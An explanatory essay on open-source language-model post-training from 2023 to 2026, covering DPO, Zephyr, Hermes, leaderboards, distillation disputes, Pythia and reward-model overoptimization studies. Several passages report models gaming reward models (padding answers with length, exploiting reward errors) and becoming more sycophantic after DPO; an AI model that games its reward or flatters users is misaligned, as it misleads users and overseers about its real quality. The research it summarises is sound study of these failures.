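By 2025, DPO and GRPO had largely replaced PPO in published recipes, and large developers have since moved away from DPO. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers traced this change in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, recorded in June 2026. In 2024, Meta used six rounds of SFT and DPO for Llama 3, with no online reinforcement learning. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most leading open-weight developers made reinforcement learning the main stage and incorporated human preferences into the reward. Several now train a separate specialist model for each subject and distil the specialists into one model.

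The Allen Institute kept DPO as a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning in OLMo 3, a model family with public data and code. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on OLMo 3, attributed its simpler recipe partly to the size of the organisation, since a big company can give each specialist model its own team.

Lambert thinks DPO is most useful for refining a model trained on other models' outputs, as OLMo 3 was, and still recommends it to teams building their first training recipe. Timbers suspects that DPO has declined partly because of fashion, because Nvidia reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in one of its 2026 models.

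Academic groups still use DPO widely, and one reason is that it needs less compute than GRPO. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a DPO run took about 33 hours on one H100, while GRPO needed four. DPO can also teach things that GRPO cannot easily teach. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), models had to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. DPO brought large gains, but GRPO brought small ones because the models seldom gave the text's answer on their own, which left few good attempts to reward. The DPO pairs already contained the right answers.

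### Zephyr

The first widely used model trained with DPO was Zephyr, which the company Hugging Face trained with TRL and released in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) began with Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral. After a first attempt at SFT on about 1.5 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5, the model made capitalisation errors and tended to open with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", so they cut the data to about 200,000 dialogues.

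The team used preference data from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which made the pairs harder to tell apart than if they had always paired the best answer with the worst. They then ran DPO with β at 0.1. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and nobody had to collect human judgements.

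On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored 90.6%, slightly behind Llama 2 Chat's 92.7%, and it was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 provided the preference data used to train Zephyr and also judged these chat tests, so part of the improvement may reflect the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

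SFT was still necessary, because the base model performed terribly when the team applied DPO to it directly. The team published their code and instructions as the *Alignment Handbook* so that others could repeat the whole process. They said they had not considered safety, such as whether Zephyr gave harmful answers, because suitable training data would be harder to make.

### OpenHermes, Axolotl and Nous Research

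Enthusiasts were already tuning models for one another. In late 2023, one of them, known as Teknium, made OpenHermes 2.5 through supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B on about a million examples, most of them written by GPT-4. Maxime Labonne then applied DPO to OpenHermes and released the result as NeuralHermes. The DPO training took about an hour on one A100 GPU.

Many of these people used Axolotl, a free program that Wing Lian started in 2023. Users name the base model, the data and the method in a short settings file, and Axolotl trains the model using Hugging Face's libraries, including TRL for DPO, so they don't have to write training code. Others can run the same file or change one line of it. Like the written list of PPO details, this meant newcomers could do without some of the practical knowledge that had been hard to pass on.

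Teknium also co-founded Nous Research, which released its own Hermes models. The group started as an open-source community in 2022 and became a company in 2023, according to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*. In January 2024 it published versions of a Hermes model with and without DPO, which let users compare the two.

Nous Research wants its models to follow the values of the person using them instead of those of the company that made them. When it introduced Hermes 3 in 2024, it complained that many closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". Nous's *A NEW FRONTIER MODEL OF OPEN SOURCE AI* calls the alternative "individual-alignment" and explains that the training data "aggressively encourages" Hermes 3 to exactly follow its system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation starts. A person running Hermes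 at home writes this prompt, but when a business offers Hermes to customers, the business writes it and may want something different from what the customers want.

Nous also described Hermes 4, released in 2025, as "neutrally aligned". This claim is hard to defend because someone has to choose the example answers, and even training a model to always comply reflects a view about when to comply. More recently, Nous tuned a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts. Nous chose those values itself, so the experiment fits the idea of offering people a choice of many models better than it fits neutrality.

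Fortune (2025) reported that Nous had raised about $20 million before the crypto investment firm Paradigm put in most of a further $50 million. In October 2026, Nous raised another $90 million to sell businesses its Hermes agent, which carries out tasks such as web searches and coding (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). The money increased the scale of the work. VentureBeat reported that training the largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, over a thousand times as many as a Zephyr run took on slower chips. Anyone can still download Hermes 4, but hardly any volunteers could afford to repeat its training.

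### How leaderboards steered the work

DPO made it easy to produce a new model, and developers wanted to know whose was best. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness already provided most of what they needed. It runs a model through standard tests with fixed, public prompts, which makes scores from different groups easier to compare. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* documentation lists Nvidia, Cohere and Nous Research among the harness's users.

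In 2023 Hugging Face opened a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the leaderboard as "just a wrapper" around EleutherAI's harness, which ran on Hugging Face's spare computing power. This let hobbyists get their models tested alongside those of large companies. The archive of the first version holds 7,059 datasets.

When Zephyr came out, the leaderboard ranked models on four multiple-choice tests. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers knowledge of many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular misconceptions. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that the leaderboard did not directly measure the quality of conversation, which they had mainly set out to improve.

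Preference tuning affected scores on these tests unequally. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 but did not change factual knowledge. A gain of that size on one test in four lifts the average by about 3 points, so DPO was an easy way to move up the leaderboard. Some of the apparent gains were also unreliable, because UltraFeedback originally included questions from TruthfulQA, and models tuned on it, including Zephyr, had therefore trained on part of the test. The Allen Institute later published a copy of the dataset without those questions.

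In 2024, Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA from its leaderboard and switched to harder tests, which *Challenging Human-Level Models* described as "harder to game". It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, as burtenshaw announced on the company's website. Neither version of the leaderboard tested whether a model would help someone do harm. EleutherAI's harness can run other tests, including ones that users write, so this omission was a decision about what to rank.

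Ivison and colleagues' results show that such a ranking could miss a large drop in safety. They ran DPO on 20,465 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following improved and factual knowledge was unchanged, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. The researchers suggest that Arena's voters generally prefer more toxic answers. DPO raised the safety score slightly when they used Anthropic's comparisons instead, so the method itself was not the cause. PPO on the Arena data lowered the score less, to 79.4.

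Preference data can also cause unintended harm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after each stage of its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Many of the training pairs simply matched a large model's answer against a much smaller model's, and DPO on those pairs made the model more sycophantic than DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

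## What still came from the frontier laboratories

Many of the answers in those OLMo 3 pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen models, and GPT-4.1 belongs to OpenAI. Even a non-profit that publishes all its data and code used companies' models to make some of that data. Outsiders have relied on larger developers for methods, human comparisons, model-written answers, automatic judges and base models. Since 2023 they have come to depend much less on larger developers for some of these, and have turned to new suppliers for others.

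### Methods and human comparisons

In 2023 nearly all the collectives' methods came from laboratory papers. CarperAI and OpenAssistant both set out to repeat InstructGPT's three training steps. But laboratories were already disclosing less. OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method from its GPT-4 report, published that March.

By 2026 outsiders no longer needed the frontier laboratories' research much. Direct preference optimization (DPO) came from Stanford, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came from DeepSeek. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published a third approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. A small team can combine these methods into a complete training recipe without a paper from OpenAI or Anthropic.

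Much of the early work used two collections of human comparisons. CarperAI, Huang's team and the DPO team all used OpenAI's summarisation data, and StableVicuna's reward model relied far more on Anthropic's comparisons than on those from OpenAssistant's volunteers.

These datasets saved outsiders a large expense, but they also determined whose judgements outsiders studied. Anthropic's came from crowdworkers in the United States who compared replies by its own models of 2021 and 2022, and those replies look less and less like a current model's. When Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets, the best average score came from UltraFeedback, which uses ratings produced by GPT-4. Nvidia has since paid annotators for newer human comparisons and released more than 40,000 of them in 2025 as HelpSteer3-Preference. Outsiders therefore now depend little on human data from OpenAI and Anthropic,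 though the replacement also came from a very large company.

### Answers written by GPT models

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, let a small team avoid writing most of its training examples. In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned this way. The group started with 175 human-written tasks, each with an example answer. It showed a few at a time to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and asked for new tasks in the same style, with answers. This produced 52,000 SFT examples for less than $500. Tuning took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $100.

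Alpaca's developers ran a small blind comparison in which Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. They took the public demo down within about a week, citing its cost and the model's false statements.

Vicuna's developers, from Berkeley and other universities, used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they didn't have to query OpenAI. Training LLaMA 13B to reproduce ChatGPT's side of each conversation cost about $300. Since real users had written the prompts, the exchanges were also longer and more varied than Alpaca's.

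UltraFeedback, from a team led by Tsinghua University, used OpenAI's GPT-4 mainly for judgements. The team drew four answers to each of its 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave written reasons. Hugging Face used these scores to make the preference pairs for Zephyr's DPO training.

A rough calculation puts the cost of such a dataset at $20,000, assuming GPT-4 scored one quality of all four answers in each call, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 300. At 2023 list prices, that is about 8 cents a call for 256,000 calls. The total is far more than Alpaca cost but very little for judgements of 256,000 answers on four scales. The judgements still needed checking. Argilla, a data company, found answers that GPT-4 had criticised harshly in words but that had an overall score of 10 out of 10.

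Open projects relied heavily on GPT models for written answers in 2023. One risk of this became clear in January 2024, when OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the model that had generated Alpaca's 52,000 instruction-response pairs. The pairs remain available, but researchers can no longer generate a new set from the same model.

### Style without knowledge

Alpaca's near-tie suggested that a few hundred dollars might be enough to catch up with OpenAI. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that idea at Berkeley in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output from ShareGPT, from a research collection and from chat servers. They then trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

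About 70 crowdworkers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The researchers wrote that the quality initially surprised them.

On tests with known answers, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models on any benchmark the team tried, and sometimes did worse. These benchmarks covered factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. The scores below are from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The narrow data consisted of 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had generated to resemble those questions.

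| Model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT data | After narrow question data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks had mostly copied its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, much like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong, which crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss.

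Adding imitation data soon stopped helping, while using larger base models kept improving the scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could not cheaply close the gap and that outsiders would gain most by building better base models. This advice was discouraging for volunteers, because building base models was the work they could least afford.

The study tested only models with at most 13 billion parameters, and it tried only SFT, without using ChatGPT's judgements for preference tuning. The researchers also thought imitation was useful when the base model is already strong, because copying another model's style saves the work of writing example answers. Their models became less toxic as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does, so a group that copied ChatGPT in this way also copied OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse.

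### Distilling worked reasoning

Within weeks, results from Microsoft's Orca cast doubt on the pessimistic reading. Its developers collected millions of step-by-step explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so training on richer answers in much larger quantities did transfer some ability.

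Stronger evidence came in January 2025, when DeepSeek tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, most of them long worked solutions. One of the tuned models, a small Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47% when it was trained directly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, without R1's solutions.

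Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere soon showed how little data this could take. For s1, they chose 1,000 difficult questions and collected worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took about seven GPU-hours and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50%, or from 8 to 15 correct answers out of only 30. The group later replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's.

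These results are more consistent with the Berkeley study than they first appear. Narrow training also worked in that study, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT on factual questions. Mathematics is a similarly narrow target, and Qwen's base models were far stronger at it than LLaMA had been. Training on a thousand solutions probably taught s1 to reason at greater length using what it already knew, but would not have supplied missing facts about history or medicine.

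R1's other attraction was its licence, which explicitly allows people to train other models on its outputs. By 2026 a team could download a strong teacher model, run it on its own or rented machines, and keep the exact version for later experiments. Most projects no longer have to rely on GPT models for answers, although many still rely on some stronger model.

### Models as judges

Vicuna's developers also popularised the use of GPT-4 to grade other models' answers. They had it score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was more than 90% of ChatGPT's. The figure was widely repeated, but it was a ratio of GPT-4's scores and did not mean that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's abilities.

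Some of the same researchers then tested GPT-4 as a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. Length also affected results on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compared with itself should win half the time. Telling it to be more verbose raised its win rate to 64%, and telling it to be concise cut the rate to 23%. The benchmark's developers later added a correction for length.

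By late 2023 a small team might use GPT-4 to write training examples, rank preference pairs and grade the finished model, with no human judgement at any stage. Errors that GPT-4 could not detect would pass through all three stages.

This dependence has fallen furthest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Open reward models and open-weight judges now cover much of the rest, but they were often trained on GPT-4's ratings. Researchers also keep using OpenAI's models as judges because scores from a new judge are hard to compare with old ones. For open-ended answers, I would call the dependence moderate in 2026, down from very strong in 2023.

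### What the contracts forbid

In its terms of 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". That November, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) kept the ban but allowed customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models and to build classifiers that they did not distribute. The classifier exception is of little use to open projects, which aim to distribute their models. OpenAI's services agreement still forbids competing models "except for a Permitted Exception", and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also bar customers from using Claude to train competing models.

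It is unclear how these clauses apply to a university or volunteer group. A 7-billion-parameter research model hardly competes with ChatGPT, but someone could build a product on it. The contract binds the customer who accepted it, but a person who downloads a dataset from a public website may never have agreed to it. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any academic or volunteer project over distillation. Stanford nevertheless cited OpenAI's terms as one reason for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca. The uncertainty mattered most to startups, which could not tell whether an openly licensed model was trained on data that its makers had been free to use.

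ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument became political when frontier laboratories accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that run large networks of accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies based on network addresses, account details and other technical evidence, most of which outsiders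 cannot check.

Anthropic called distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objected to the purpose and the means of access. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction between authorised and adversarial distillation.

The techniques would have been familiar to any small team. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model, which is close to what UltraFeedback did with GPT-4. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, probably fewer than UltraFeedback needed. MiniMax's was far larger, at 13 million. In a separate disclosure to a congressional committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs and found ways around OpenAI's access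 restrictions.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of "stealing proprietary US technology". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. A Moonshot employee joked about a world record, since K3 had appeared only 15 days after Claude Fable 5, the model it had supposedly copied. The short gap is good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out a late round of tuning on them, which can take days or hours, or earlier use of older Claude models.

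李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported that Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin denied K3 was a distilled copy and credited original changes to its architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, also conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the "critical core" of their model development. Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not released those two models by then, and R1 came out in January 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. These errors weaken the advisory as evidence of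 how much distillation contributed to particular models, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common practice. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of double standards because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Those companies and Ai2 do distill Chinese models, but the ministry's comparison overlooks permission. Qwen and DeepSeek publish many models under licences that allow distillation, whereas Claude's terms forbid using it to train a competitor. OpenAI made its own public accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

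Observers still disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that industry routinely used distillation and noted that it is not illegal. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to tune a Qwen model. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

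Some later evidence suggests this factor is substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its GLM-5.5 model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The explanation came from one anonymous source, and the company did not comment.

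The safeguards may also affect people outside this rivalry. Anthropic tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers had exploited them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that helped extract reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A student who sends 50,000 similar prompts to build a preference dataset could look much like a distiller, and might never learn that the answers were deliberately worse.

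### Recipes without a hidden step

Ai2's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, is the best evidence that outsiders could tune a model to a high standard and document everything. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and published the data, code and tests for each stage. In Ai2's evaluation, the tuned models scored higher on average than Meta's own tuned versions of the same base models. Ai2 had done what CarperAI promised two years earlier, but with a large paid staff and a base model that Meta had trained.

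The training recipe was open, but some of its data came from frontier laboratories' models. GPT-4o judged the preference pairs, following UltraFeedback's method, and GPT-4o and Claude generated part of the SFT data. Another group could reuse the published data, but to make a new version for a different language or purpose, it would have to pay those laboratories and accept their terms.

Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 then found a way to do without the judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen answers and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones, without checking which answer in each pair was better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs with DPO matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen answers came from a weaker model than the one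 being trained, so the gain must have come from the difference between the two answers.

OLMo 3 used the same idea in November 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model supplying the better answers. This removed much of the need for GPT judgements but made the model somewhat more sycophantic.

Unlike Tülu 3, OLMo 3 also has an open base model with published training data. Training the larger, 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about EleutherAI's annual budget. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen's model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. Ai2 could afford this because the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had endowed it and the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia had committed $152 million to its open models.

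The laboratories also adopted ideas from outsiders. Meta tuned Llama 3 with Stanford's DPO. In 2023, a small team of researchers at Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva introduced YaRN, a technique for making a model accept longer inputs. DeepSeek used it in V3, as did OpenAI in its gpt-oss models in 2025. Outsiders therefore did more than copy the laboratories, though an idea costs much less to supply than a base model.

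### New suppliers of base models

Most of the fine-tuned models that attracted attention in 2023 were built on Meta's LLaMA. EleutherAI's Pythia was fully open but weaker, and few other groups could train anything comparable. France's Mistral became the main alternative that autumn.

There is now a wider choice of open-weight models. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list 21 organisations with open-weight model families, including EleutherAI, Ai2 and a Swiss national project. Only four are Chinese companies, but the number of suppliers is a poor guide to use. Longpre and colleagues estimated in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. Even well-funded decentralised projects have relied on Chinese models. Prime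 Intellect started INTELLECT-2 from an Alibaba model and INTELLECT-3 from one by Z.AI.

The strongest of these models are too large for most small groups to run. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100 GPUs, and running it would require more. Volunteers and academics mostly tune the smaller Qwen models, and relying on one model family can distort research. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a mathematical Qwen model at random raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo models. Anyone who had tested a new reinforcement learning method only on Qwen could have credited the method with gains that came from a quirk of the base model.

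Volunteers now depend much less on OpenAI and Anthropic, but they still depend on companies that can afford large base models, mostly different ones. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way OpenAI switched off text-davinci-003, and the usual licences allow distillation, but no licence guarantees the next release. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. Volunteers who tune Chinese models to avoid relying on American companies may therefore still depend on American chips and, if Anthropic is right, on Claude's answers.

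## Effects on who does safety research and what they study

EleutherAI opposes letting "a small, elite circle" monopolize influential research. Widening that circle could mean bringing in different people, letting them study different questions, or tuning models to a wider range of values. Open models and tools clearly helped outsiders study new questions. They also gave some people a way into the field, although nobody knows how many would have found another. They have done much less to widen the range of values that models learn.

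### Careers that began at EleutherAI

EleutherAI's Discord server at first had a single channel for alignment, a subject many core members thought important but secondary to building models. The channel grew into several, with reading groups on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a later post about its alignment work, EleutherAI reported that all its founders had left to do alignment research full-time. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an alignment company, and Gao joined OpenAI, where he studied how RLHF goes wrong. After CarperAI, Castricato continued to work on preference tuning at SynthLabs and EleutherAI.

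Leahy credited EleutherAI with giving him the skills and friendships he needed for his next step. That is some evidence that the group mattered, but people who tried to copy GPT-3 in their spare time might well have gone into AI research anyway. Gao's move also shifted a researcher from outside groups to a frontier laboratory.

EleutherAI's mentoring programme for beginners, the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), first ran in August 2025, without a budget and at short notice. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and 99 were still active at the end. At least four workshop papers followed, and most of the participants involved had not published before.

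One participant went on to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and thought SOAR had made them look like an aspiring researcher rather than a physicist jumping on a bandwagon. However, EleutherAI chose which testimonials to publish, and its retrospective does not report what happened to the 350 or more applicants it turned away. Comparing their careers with those of similar applicants who got in would give a much better idea of what the programme achieved.

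SOAR also seems to lead into AI research generally more than into safety. Of the four papers, only one, on preventing false statements by language models, is close to safety. The others deal with piano music, audio compression and how vision models handle space. MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors that summer and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026, some of them from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Newcomers in 2026 therefore had other ways into safety research, though SOAR stands out for seeking people with little research experience.

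Open participation does not guarantee a varied group. Nearly nine in ten of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered its survey were men.

### Pythia and the study of training

Researchers need copies of a language model from different stages of training to study how it changes as it learns. Few outsiders had them before Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced *Pythia*, a family of models that EleutherAI had built for this purpose. None of the public families they compared it with offered more than 30 of these copies, called checkpoints, for every model, whereas Pythia offers 154.

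Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate texts removed. All models trained on the same version of the dataset received the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The team saved a copy of each model before training began, ten more during the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps. It also published software that reconstructs the exact training data for each step.

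This makes controlled comparisons possible. If a 12-billion-parameter model has an ability that a 70-million-parameter one lacks, differences in training text cannot explain it. A researcher can also find the checkpoint at which a behaviour first appears and look up the text the model had just been trained on.

In one of three studies, Biderman and colleagues went back to earlier model checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training after changing most of the masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias. This is direct evidence that the training text caused some of the bias, and researchers could not have obtained it by testing a finished model.

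Another study tested whether models are more likely to memorise a passage if it appears early or late in training. The position made no difference, so a developer could not protect private text by moving it earlier or later.

The third study examined whether models did better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do so after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. The pattern was largely absent from smaller models and earlier checkpoints.

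All three studies concern base models. They show that Pythia widened the range of questions outsiders could ask about language models, but they provide little evidence about preference tuning, which other researchers later used Pythia to study.

### Flaws that outsiders found in RLHF

Anthropic had observed in 2022 that a language model trained for too long against a reward model begins to exploit the reward model's errors. Having people measure this problem, called overoptimization, is expensive because they have to judge new answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's judgements, optimised answers against that second model, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were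 improving.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, following this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, for example, the score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148.

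Gao's team worked at OpenAI, but outsiders could use the same design with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. It either used the lowest score any model gave an answer or reduced the average score when the models' scores differed. Both methods reduced overoptimization in PPO, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. The experiments took a fair amount of compute, including about 700 GPU-hours to write and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

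In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this problem also affects DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods. They tried seven settings of β for each combination of method and model size, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

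All three methods showed the same rise and fall. When β was low, which let the models move further from the original, most runs produced their best summaries within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. Gao's formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in *d* did too, so the experiment supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

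The most troubling result for a small team was that the usual training measurements were poor indicators of summary quality. Among models of the same size, those that ordered more of the preference pairs correctly did not write noticeably better summaries. Someone who watched only the loss could easily train past the best point.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined what PPO was actually improving. They used TRL and LoRA to tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three sets of preferences. One came from human raters, one from votes on the technical question site Stack Exchange, and one from a language model prompted to write good and bad replies. PPO made the answers longer with all three sets.

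To see how much this mattered, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length. They then ran PPO again with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a chosen length. They used OpenAI language models to judge the resulting answers against those from the SFT model.

| Source of preferences | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Ordinary PPO, win rate | Length-only PPO, win rate |
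|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-written replies (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The judges may have liked long answers too, but that can't fully explain the result. On the human-rated data, the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered length-only PPO's win rate from 64% to 51% on the model-written replies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty stops the model from padding its answers with repetition and makes it add description instead. Their penalty was stronger than Anthropic's, which was very weak and which Anthropic doubted had any effect.

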